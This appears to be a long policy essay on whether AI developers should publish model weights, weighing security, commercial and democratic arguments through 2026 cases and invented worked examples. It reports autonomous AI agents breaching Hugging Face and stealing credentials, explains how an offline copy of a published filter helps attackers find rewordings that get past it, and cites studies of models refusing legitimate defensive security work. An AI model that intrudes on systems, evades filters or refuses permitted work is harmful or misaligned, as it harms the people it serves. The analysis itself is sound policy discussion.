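The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1. In hacking, it scored no better than o3 on any test, and the extra training made little difference. Without hints, none of the models completed any of the simulated attacks on a computer network.

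OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded from these results that the model had not reached the High level in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public, but judged the added risk small, and OpenAI published the weights.

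The study probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead of other open models, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same harmful training. It may understate how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because their specialist data was limited and their tools were simple. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to release.

The comparison with existing models measures only marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do. If each new open model is slightly more capable than the last, every release could pass the comparison even as the models progress from harmless to dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves, and say developers should also consider the absolute level of danger.

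### Anthropic's position in 2026

In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models, and US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, opposed restrictions on such models. Google and OpenAI signed it after some hesitation. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign.

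In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, Amodei said the company opposes a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei was more concerned about authoritarian governments building the most powerful models, whether or not they published the weights. To prevent that, Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of someone else's.

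To prevent misuse, Anthropic asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks open weights may carry more risk because developers can't monitor or withdraw them, but he wants tests to determine whether a particular model does. He also disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

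### If a rival releases an equal model

Withholding a model achieves little if someone else soon publishes an equally capable one, as happened to some extent with GPT-2. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, several researchers reproduced all or part of the model during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced a plan to publish his version in defiance of OpenAI. The company had expected replication from the start, and hoped only to limit how many groups attempted it at first and to give others time to prepare.

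Suppose, in the invented example, that there is a chance r that a rival will immediately publish a model with the same abilities and dangers. If it does, any disaster will happen anyway and the developer loses a year of benefits by waiting, giving an expected value of −10. Waiting with perfect tests is therefore worth 38 − 48r, against 10 for publishing now, so it is the better choice as long as r is below about 58%. A developer well ahead of every open model can therefore justify waiting more easily than one that is catching up.

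One reply is that even a short delay is useful. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, a July 2026 blog post, argues that defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it first, because attackers with equal tools could do a lot of damage before defenders finished patching. This is a good reply for software flaws, which a company may be able to fix in weeks. It is weaker for biology if Amodei is right that defences take years, since the best open models are only about three months behind the best closed ones.

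Another reply is to hold rivals to the same rules. Mandatory testing would stop a cautious developer from losing out to a careless one, but only where governments enforce it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is also in China's interest. Until such an agreement exists, the objection remains strong against any developer that withholds a model on its own.

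### Who gains from caution

Companies that sell access to closed models benefit when competitors cannot publish open ones. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules could protect the largest companies. In the Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Masnick points out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. Masnick also dismisses complaints about distillation, comparing it to learning from other people's results, and notes that Anthropic had to pay authors a large settlement for building a library of pirated books. Masnick argues that restricting open-weight models would ensure that developers everywhere built on non-American tools.

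Amodei replies that the aim has never been to shield American AI companies from competition, and that the proposed tests would cover Anthropic's own models. The irreversibility argument also doesn't depend on who makes it. Seger and colleagues had no model to sell when they made it, and OpenAI, which does sell closed models, applied a worst-case test and then published the weights.

These replies answer the charge that the argument is an excuse, but they don't address the worry about how the rules would work. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed Anthropic's proposals, finds the cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. Even a test that treats open and closed models alike could have unequal effects. A company might pass with a dangerous model because it hosts the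 model behind filters and monitors its users, while a company wanting to publish the same weights would fail. If the security argument is correct, that difference is justified, but it still gives closed-model companies a financial interest in where regulators set the pass mark.

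## Choosing on security grounds to open

Security specialists have long distrusted secrecy. They argue that a system is fragile if its safety depends on nobody knowing how it works, because somebody will eventually find out. This is a good reason to publish many parts of an AI system, but a weaker reason to publish the weights than supporters of open models often assume.

### Secrets and reviewers

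In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military ciphers, one of which was that a cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a short key easily, but replacing every cipher machine it owns is slow and expensive. The principle therefore allows only secrets that are easy to change after a leak.

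Weights make a poor secret by this standard, since a developer cannot change them after a theft as it can a password. This doesn't mean the developer should publish them. Kerckhoffs was writing about designs, which are of little use to an enemy without the key, whereas weights that can help with an attack are useful by themselves. The principle applies better to the filters, servers and account checks around a model, which should keep working when attackers know how they are built.

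The other traditional argument is that many reviewers find more flaws. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The record is mixed. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was in public code for two years before researchers found it in April 2014. Publishing code does not fund its review, and OpenSSL received only about $2,000 a year in donations even though millions of websites used it. However, a fix was available within a week of the discovery.

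Attackers can read public code too. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* showed that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. The proof starts from a standard result that after t hours of testing and repair, software's failure rate is about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Suppose that hiding the code makes flaws λ times harder for both testers and attackers to find. The testers then do the equivalent of t/λ hours of testing, so the failure rate for someone who can see the code is λK/t. Attackers can't see it, which slows them by a factor of λ, so the rate for them is K/t, the same as if the code were open.

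For example, if K = 1, λ = 5 and the system gets 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw when the code is open. If the code is closed, the testing counts as only 2,000 hours, so an attacker who has the code needs about 2,000 hours. An attacker without it needs five times as long, or about 10,000 hours, the same as when the code is open.

The result holds only if there are many independent flaws, people find them at random, and somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found. Anderson wanted to draw attention to the cases where these assumptions fail, in which openness may favour either attackers or defenders. Copied weights break the assumption about fixing, since the developer cannot correct them. The assumption of independence fails when flaws resemble each other. Anderson describes the processors that protect cash-machine PINs, whose obscure designs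 attracted little attention for years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had delayed the attacks, but it had also kept away people who might have found the weaknesses earlier.

### Reviewing something nobody can read

In the July 2026 letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Nvidia, Microsoft and the other signatories say that open-source software showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* similarly says that open-source software succeeded because it is observable.

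Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, objects that the comparison fails because nobody can read weights the way they read code. The signatories are really arguing that open models are safe because people can test them.

Testing is still valuable, and researchers with their own copy of a model can keep testing it without worrying that the owner will close their accounts. But people who want a model's dangerous abilities can keep using the faulty version, so outside review of open weights mainly protects those who want the model to behave well.

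### The defenders' case

The signatories concede that developers lose control of the weights they release. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can also fail or be broken into, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Huxiu counted 25 signatories on the letter's first day, and there were more than 270 by August 3.

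Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, gives reasons to expect defenders to gain more from AI than attackers do. Defenders are far more numerous, have far more graphics chips, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. According to Saxe, a skilled and well-funded team of attackers can already break into any organisation it chooses, so AI adds less to what such a team can do.

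Outnumbering attackers may not be enough. Anderson gives the extreme example of a system with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one flaw and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws and has roughly a 99.9% chance of missing the one the attacker found. Finding most of the flaws would take the defender about a million times the attacker's effort. Real systems may have far fewer flaws, and Saxe's other point, that defenders control the system, is a partial answer. Defenders can block many attacks without finding every flaw by requiring a second proof of identity at login or limiting what each account can reach.

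Most of this supports wide access to capable models, whether open or closed. Saxe wants the best hacking abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring to catch abuse, and expects attackers to avoid monitored services. The essay's case for open weights depends mainly on who supplies them. Saxe asks readers to imagine that 80% of AI use in liberal democracies runs on models under indirect Chinese control, which execute commands on those countries' servers. Saxe admits that stronger American open models would give attackers more unmonitored capability, but argues that the danger of relying on Chinese-controlled models "dramatically outweighs" this risk.

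Saxe gives no estimate for either danger. The worry is reasonable, but releasing an American model helps only if companies switch to it. Until then, companies can reduce the danger by limiting what any model may do on their servers.

### Models that defenders can run privately

Open weights also let defenders analyse attacks when commercial models' safeguards can block the work, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) illustrates. In July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into part of the company's systems through a malicious dataset, then stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. Its staff then ran GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model, on the company's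 own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

Cybersecurity Dive later reported that two closed OpenAI models had carried out the attack autonomously, which Hugging Face did not know when it published its account. The incident supports the signatories' claim that closed models are not safe by default. It also complicates Saxe's argument, since the model that helped Hugging Face recover was Chinese. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

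Refusals also hindered defenders in a national student competition. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students typed while defending live computer systems. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 43.8% for requests to strengthen a system against attack and 34.3% for requests to analyse malicious software. Telling the model that the work was authorised did not help. The refusal rate was 21.8% for requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% for the rest. When the researchers removed the mention from the refused requests, the rate for the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%.

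The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused least, at 6.6%, compared with 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this difference reflects how each company trained its model more than whether it published the weights. Open weights help defenders because they can train the remaining refusals away, though attackers can do the same.

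### Early access for selected defenders

Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders. In Anthropic's July statement, he also denies that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite of each claim is at least as likely. The advantages Saxe lists are specific to computing. In biology, Amodei's main example, defenders do not control the system under attack.

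Another way to help defenders is to give them a powerful model before anyone else has it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the largest attempt so far. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead offered hosted access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The model found old flaws in two open-source programs, whose code anyone could already inspect. One flaw was 27 years old and in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The other was 16 years old and in the video software FFmpeg, on a line that automated tests had run five million times.

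By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Repairs to open-source software were slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75, or about 14%. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

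This backlog is a good argument for giving defenders a head start, because attackers with the same model could have exploited the flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. It also weakens the claim that defenders mainly need more access to models, since many of the maintainers needed people and money to make repairs.

A head start for a few organisations leaves out most defenders. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, so the programme reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic also expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. In the meantime, a private company was choosing whom to protect, and Axios' *Anthropic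 and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

Anthropic has since tried to reach more defenders without giving them the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which the model scans a customer's code and returns suggested patches, but the customer can't ask it to write an attack. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals. These arrangements address some of the refusals Hugging Face met, but a victim must still send sensitive data to an outside company and must have been approved before the attack.

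Many defenders want both kinds of access. Eight of Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners, or their parent companies, signed the July letter. Several of them also joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which 37 companies founded three days after the letter appeared. The alliance's launch statement, Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, says the world needs both open and closed models.

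### Opening the protective parts

A developer can keep a model's weights closed and still publish the tools that make it safer. The case for opening these tools is stronger than the case for opening the weights, because most of the tools are little use to an attacker by themselves.

Filters are one example. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight reasoning models that check text against a written policy supplied by the company using them. A small developer can therefore use a capable filter without training one, and can change the rules by editing the policy.

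Tools for testing models are also widely available. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published Inspect, its software for building and running tests. Anthropic published Petri the following year. In Petri, one AI model plays the users and simulates the tools that the tested model can call, and another scores the resulting conversations for behaviour such as deception. Outsiders can use such tools to check a developer's claims with the developer's own methods.

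Servers raise a different problem, because users normally have to take the owner's word for what happens to their data. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for a phone, to reduce that trust. Apple publishes the software that runs on the servers and records a digital fingerprint of each version in a public log. Before sending a request, the phone checks the server's signed statement of what it is running against the log, and encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed version can read it. Researchers can inspect the published version for anything that stores or leaks data. They still have to trust the hardware that signs the statement, and a matching fingerprint does not prove that the software has no flaws.

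| Release | What the developer opened | What stayed closed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | The weights of two filter models, under the Apache 2.0 licence | The training data; the filters on OpenAI's own services |
| Inspect (UK AI Security Institute) | The code for building and running tests | The Institute's most sensitive tests |
| Petri (Anthropic) | The auditing code and a set of test scenarios | The weights of Anthropic's own models |
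| Private Cloud Compute (Apple) | The server software in runnable form; the source code of some security components | Most of the source code; the secret keys in the hardware |

Publishing a filter helps attackers, because they can practise against their own copy. Suppose that one in every 1,000 rewordings of a forbidden request gets past a filter, and that a hosted service bans an account after 20 blocked attempts. An attacker with one account has about a 2% chance of getting the request through before the ban. With a copy of the filter, the same attacker can test 5,000 rewordings without the service seeing them, which gives a better than 99% chance of finding one that works, and then send only that one to the service.

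A company can limit this risk by following Kerckhoffs's principle of keeping secret what it can easily change. It can build on a published filter but write its own policy, retrain the filter periodically, and watch for suspicious accounts. An attacker's practice copy then no longer matches the filter in use. The protection is weaker than that of a cryptographic key, because an attacker can guess much of a policy, but outsiders can study the filter without getting an exact copy of the defence.

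A developer could train a model on published test scenarios until it behaves well in those and no better elsewhere. For tests too, it makes sense to publish the software that runs them but keep some of the scenarios secret, and testers can replace those when they leak.

Companies disagree most about tools that search for software flaws, because attackers can use them just as defenders do. Anthropic gives the scanning tools from Glasswing only to qualifying security teams that ask for them. Cisco, a Glasswing partner, has published a specification that helps others build a system like its own. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Microsoft is contributing MDASH to the new alliance's open tools. MDASH directs several AI agents to find and debate exploitable flaws. Publishing a scanner probably adds less risk than publishing model weights, because a scanner is only as good as the model that runs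 it, and a capable model can help an attacker write one.

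## Choosing on commercial grounds

Companies make most of the large AI releases, and they need some way to recover the cost. Giving a part away can be profitable if it makes people want something else the company sells. Economists call two products complements when a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. The commercial rule is to open the complements of what the company sells and keep closed the parts it sells.

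The strongest case for this rule is that it gives open models a steady source of money. A university or charity has to raise funds for each new model, and training a large one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that profits from a release has a reason to pay for the next one and to make it good enough that people use it. Users get a model they could not have afforded to train, without relying on anyone's generosity.

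### How free weights can make money

In a hypothetical market, customers pay for a model by the million tokens, and each million costs $6 in computing. At $7, they would buy 150 million of these units a year, and they would buy 10 million fewer for each dollar added to the price. A company with a closed model makes the most profit by charging $14, because it then sells 80 million units a year and earns $8 on each.

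If the developer publishes the weights, others can host the same model without paying to train it. Competition pushes the price down to $7 a unit, which covers the computing and leaves the host $1. Suppose the developer keeps 30% of the hosting, and a chip company earns $3 on the chips used for each unit, whoever hosts it.

| Invented figures | Weights closed | Weights open |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | $14 | $7 |
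| Units sold in a year | 80 million | 150 million |
| Developer's yearly profit, before training costs | $640 million | $45 million |
| Chip company's yearly profit | $240 million | $450 million |

Publishing costs the developer $595 million a year and brings the chip company an extra $210 million. If training such a model costs less than $210 million, it makes sense for the chip company to train one and give it away. It would gain even more if somebody else paid for the training. A cloud company, which rents out computing, benefits less reliably because it earns only from customers who choose its servers.

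The result depends on how much more people use the model when it gets cheaper. If customers bought only 85 million units at $7, the chip company would gain $15 million, probably too little to pay for training. The calculation leaves out harm to anyone outside the market, so a profitable release can still be a mistake on security grounds.

### Protocols, tools, weights and data

A protocol, a shared set of rules for how programs exchange messages, is of little use unless other people adopt it. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 to give AI applications a standard way to connect to outside tools and data. Connecting 10 applications to 50 tools takes 500 connectors if each pair needs its own, but only 60 with a common protocol, because each application and each tool needs just one. OpenAI adopted the protocol in 2025. Every new tool that supports it makes Anthropic's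 Claude models more useful, and Anthropic still charges for the models.

Companies open-source developer tools for similar reasons. Meta created PyTorch, a software library for building and training models, and gave it to an independent foundation in 2022. Outsiders improve the library, chip makers adapt it to their hardware, and new recruits already know how to use it. Meta can also offer its models with tools that many developers already have. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), Meta released its latest open-weight model with support for fine-tuning in TorchTitan, a PyTorch training tool, and faster code for running the model on graphics chips.

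Companies disagree most about releasing weights because weights are the main product for some companies and a complement for others. A company that earns its money from access fees is in the same position as the developer in the example. One that sells chips, cloud services or advertising may lose little by publishing them.

Almost no company publishes its full training data or the details of its post-training. Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that people want to know what goes into a model, but the magazine notes that most providers of open weights do not fully reveal it. Publishing the data would bring a hosting service few extra sales, since customers can use the weights without it. It would also help rivals train models and give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit.

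Data also has a price. Vercel, which resells access to models, lists a version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 at a much lower price for customers who let Meta train on their inputs and outputs. What companies pay for licensed data is often secret, and Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gives Amazon a score of zero on disclosing it. Post-training methods are valuable because they can make an existing model much better, as Moonshot showed with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A detailed recipe would therefore help rivals who already have a good model.

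A company that publishes weights gives away some of the benefit of its data, because others can use the model to write training examples. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model.

### Meta's changes of policy

In February 2023, Meta released the first Llama model only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked within about a week. In July it released Llama 2 for commercial use under its own licence. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, which kept Meta's largest rivals from using the model freely. Meta also used custom licences for later versions up to Llama 4 in April 2025, including the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because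 the company did not make its money by selling access to models.

Meta's next model, Muse Spark, was closed. Meta introduced it in the spring of 2026 as the first product of its new Superintelligence Labs. According to *Life After Llama*, it led on some health and multimodal tests but fell short in coding and agentic work. In July, Meta began selling Muse Spark 1.1 to developers. Aragon Research's *Meta Monetizes AI with Muse Spark 1.1 Developer Release* links the change to pressure on technology companies to show returns on infrastructure spending. Meta could now lose access fees by releasing a model openly, so Zuckerberg's 2024 argument no longer fully applied.

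Zuckerberg nevertheless promised in August to resume open releases. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that he warned in an August 10 essay against a few companies, institutions or governments controlling advanced AI. He also defended distillation, saying people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. That principle would help a company that is behind, and ABC News notes that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

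On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open model in more than a year. The model has 30 billion weights and runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta trained it on data generated by the closed Muse Spark models.

Muse Spark Open followed on October 15, with 816 billion weights. Meta gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public. It released the weights, a model card and software for running and adapting the model, but no training data (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

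| Model | What Meta released | Licence | What Meta kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Llama 4 (2023–2025) | Weights and code for running them | Custom Llama licences | Training data and training code |
| Muse Spark (spring 2026) | Access through Meta's services | Terms of service | The weights and everything behind them |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Weights | Apache 2.0 | The larger Muse models that generated its training data |
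| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Weights and tools for running and adapting them | Muse Model License | Training data; the stronger Muse Wonder |

Meta launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, shortly before Muse Spark Open. Kitson reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) that Meta is keeping Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Alexandr Wang, who leads the company's AI work, cited security and performance. A company that wanted to sell its best model and use its second-best to attract developers would make the same choice, so we can't tell from the decision which motive mattered more.

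Critics doubt that principle had much to do with Meta's decision to release new open models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) calls Meta's AI strategy "struggling" in its full headline. Daly's *The Future is for Everyone Meta* describes Zuckerberg's essay as "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". Meta's record partly supports the critics, since the concentration of power that Zuckerberg warned about in August was already a danger in the spring, when Meta closed its models.

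### Why Chinese developers publish weights

The usual explanation for why Chinese developers release their weights is that it leads more companies to adopt their models. A foreign company may hesitate to send its data to a Chinese service, but it can run downloaded weights on its own servers or use them through a host it trusts. According to Fortune, the coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and the delivery company DoorDash gives lower-level work to Kimi K2.6. Such customers may pay the developer nothing, but they make it better known and show others that the model works.

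Chinese developers also have limited computing capacity, partly because of American export controls on chips. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that supply of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 soon ran short, and that some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars for priority. A company that cannot serve everyone who wants its model gives up fewer sales by letting others host it.

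Another explanation is that a developer in second place has little to lose by publishing its model, because few customers will pay for a closed model when a better one is available. Moonshot's revenue is evidence against a strong version of this explanation. Its annual recurring revenue, which is current income projected over a year, passed $100 million in early March 2026, and Fortune later put it above $200 million. Customers will evidently pay for a weaker model if it is cheap enough. Moonshot's Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, against $50 for Anthropic's Fable. The explanation may better fit developers with less popular models. For Moonshot, the shortage of computing seems more important.

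Moonshot also kept K3 exclusive to its own platform from July 16 until it published the weights later that month, according to the technology blog Interconnected. Early customers had to buy from Moonshot, and the promise of weights probably made them more willing to try the model.

### Nvidia and Amazon

Nvidia is the closest real case to the chip company in the example. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, says Nvidia is trying to turn open models into a commodity, meaning a cheap product available from many suppliers. Nvidia sells chips to many of the companies that host models, so it benefits from heavy use of almost any model, including models it did not make. It offers a trial of Kimi K3 on its developer site, with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model.

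In September 2026, Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) quotes the analyst Zeus Kerravala, who says that Hugging Face is the practical way for most businesses to get an open-weight model. The complement argument may also explain why Nvidia publishes much of the data for its Nemotron models. A rival that uses the data to train a better model will probably need more chips.

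Amazon, which has both a cloud business and its own chips, says it opened Ergo's weights because customers wanted control over their AI, including the ability to run it on their own hardware. Few customers can run Ergo cheaply themselves. It has 1.1 trillion weights, and *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that even the smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight data-centre chips, depending on the type of chip. Most users will therefore pay somebody to host it. Amazon's own hosting service, Bedrock, charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens.

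Releasing the weights also promotes Amazon's chips. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that the standard Bedrock service produces more than 400 tokens a second, while a limited preview on Amazon's newest chips reaches 2,200. Customers who download Ergo get the same model but may run it more slowly. Amazon has said it will also adapt other companies' models to these chips, so it can profit even if customers prefer a rival's weights.

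### Licences that charge the hosts

Several developers now publish weights under what Lambert's co-host, Florian Brand, calls a revenue-sharing licence, which is free for most users but requires large hosting companies to make a deal with the developer. Kimi K3's licence applies this requirement to hosts that, together with their affiliates, have more than $20 million in total revenue over 12 months (clause quoted in Willison, 2026). Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

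Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* reports that Moonshot asked the largest American cloud companies for 30% of their revenue from Kimi K3. The cloud companies would still have to supply the servers and find the customers. They also risked attention from Washington, where officials had accused Moonshot of distilling American models. Moonshot denies this. Outlook Business reports that a smaller Chinese company, Chinasoft International, announced a revenue-sharing agreement in July without disclosing the terms.

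If hosts in the invented example pay the developer 30% of their revenue, they must charge $10 a unit to keep the $7 they need, and customers buy 120 million units. The developer earns $4 on each of the 36 million units it hosts and $3 on each of the other 84 million, or $396 million in total. That is more than the $45 million from a free release but less than the $640 million from keeping the model closed.

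A developer short of computing capacity can earn more by opening its weights and collecting a share from other hosts than by staying closed, provided the hosts actually pay. Suppose it can serve only 20 million units a year. With closed weights, it could charge $20 a unit and earn $280 million. With open weights and a 30% share, it would earn $80 million from its own customers and $300 million from other hosts.

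Amazon's terms for Ergo resemble Moonshot's. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) describes a separate agreement for hosts whose group revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. The agreement has no fixed percentage, so calling this a revenue-share licence is a guess about what those agreements will contain. Cornelißen explains that a company of any size can use Ergo for a support chat in its own software without an agreement. Everyone may modify and sell the model, subject to a list of forbidden uses. The restriction falls mainly on rival clouds, which makes sense for a company that wants the hosting business.

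Lambert does not know whether these licences are earning money for their owners, and thinks the answer will determine whether such releases last. A low threshold also discourages adoption, because a host that has to negotiate first may offer another model instead. However, Willison found seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day its weights came out.

### When the motive changes

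Companies have paid for models that few public bodies could have funded, but they did so for commercial reasons, and users have no say in how long those reasons last. Meta published Llama for more than two years, stopped, and started again. Moonshot called the licence on its earlier Kimi models "modified MIT" and dropped that name when it tightened the terms for K3. The change can also go the other way. Amazon shut its AGI lab in July 2026, and Brand says everyone assumed its models were finished, but it released Ergo less than five months later.

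The word "open" is also useful in advertising, so companies have a reason to stretch it. Zuckerberg's essay, as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, calls Meta's planned releases "open source", although a free licence on the weights alone does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. Muse Spark Open's licence has commercial limits despite the model's name. Moonshot has been more careful, and Willison credits it with consistently describing K3 as "open weight".

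Defenders of commercial releases reply that weights remain available once published. Meta's turn to closed models did not stop anyone from running Llama 4, and a company that had fine-tuned it could keep using the result. Competition also helps, since seven outside services offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release and customers would not depend on Meta to keep it running.

If a company stops publishing its models, people can keep using the weights they already have. This is most useful to people whose needs stay the same, since a model that sorts insurance claims well today will still sort them well in three years. It is less useful to anyone competing with users of the newest models. On Amazon's internal software test, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 40.8% and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 85.3%. People who have only an old model's weights are unlikely to make a gain of that size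 by fine-tuning it, so they still depend on some company wanting to publish the next model.

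## Choosing on democratic grounds

Users had no say when Meta stopped publishing its models, or when it started again. People who object to this on democratic grounds make two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that developers should open the parts citizens need to hold institutions to account or to act without anyone's permission. The other is that the public should decide what developers open. These claims can conflict, because the public may prefer to keep some of those parts closed.

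### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things that AI companies mean by the phrase. Seger also led the paper on withholding dangerous models, published later that year.

- Use: more people can use AI, for instance because it is cheaper or simpler.
- Development: more people can help build, modify and test it.
- Profits: more people share in the money it makes. One proposal is that firms promise to donate part of any profits above roughly 1% of the world's economic output.
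- Governance: more people influence the decisions about how companies develop, use and share AI.

Publishing a model's weights helps people use and develop AI, at least if they have the hardware. It does little to spread profits, and the decision to publish can itself be undemocratic. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended the release of Stable Diffusion by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues note that Mostaque did not discuss who should make such a high-stakes decision. Stability AI, which was also unelected, made it itself.

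Researchers, too, are often vague about what they mean by "democratising". *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers that describe their work as democratising something, and found that 75% did not state the goal and 59% did not explain how the democratising would happen.

### What accountability requires

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit, and the system rejects an applicant. To contest the decision, the applicant needs to know which rules the system applies and what goals its designers set, such as fewer overpayments or faster decisions. A description of the training data would show whether the data covered people in similar circumstances. Test results would show who suffers from the system's mistakes. If the city's tests found that the system wrongly refuses 2% of native speakers and 6% of everyone else, a court or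 a newspaper could act on that without seeing the weights.

The weights alone would be much less useful to the applicant, since nobody can find the reason for a refusal by reading a list of numbers. They become useful if the city's own tests are careless or dishonest, because an outsider with a copy of the model can run new tests. But the city could instead give a copy to an independent auditor without publishing the model, which may be wiser if the weights reveal personal data.

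### X's recommendation code

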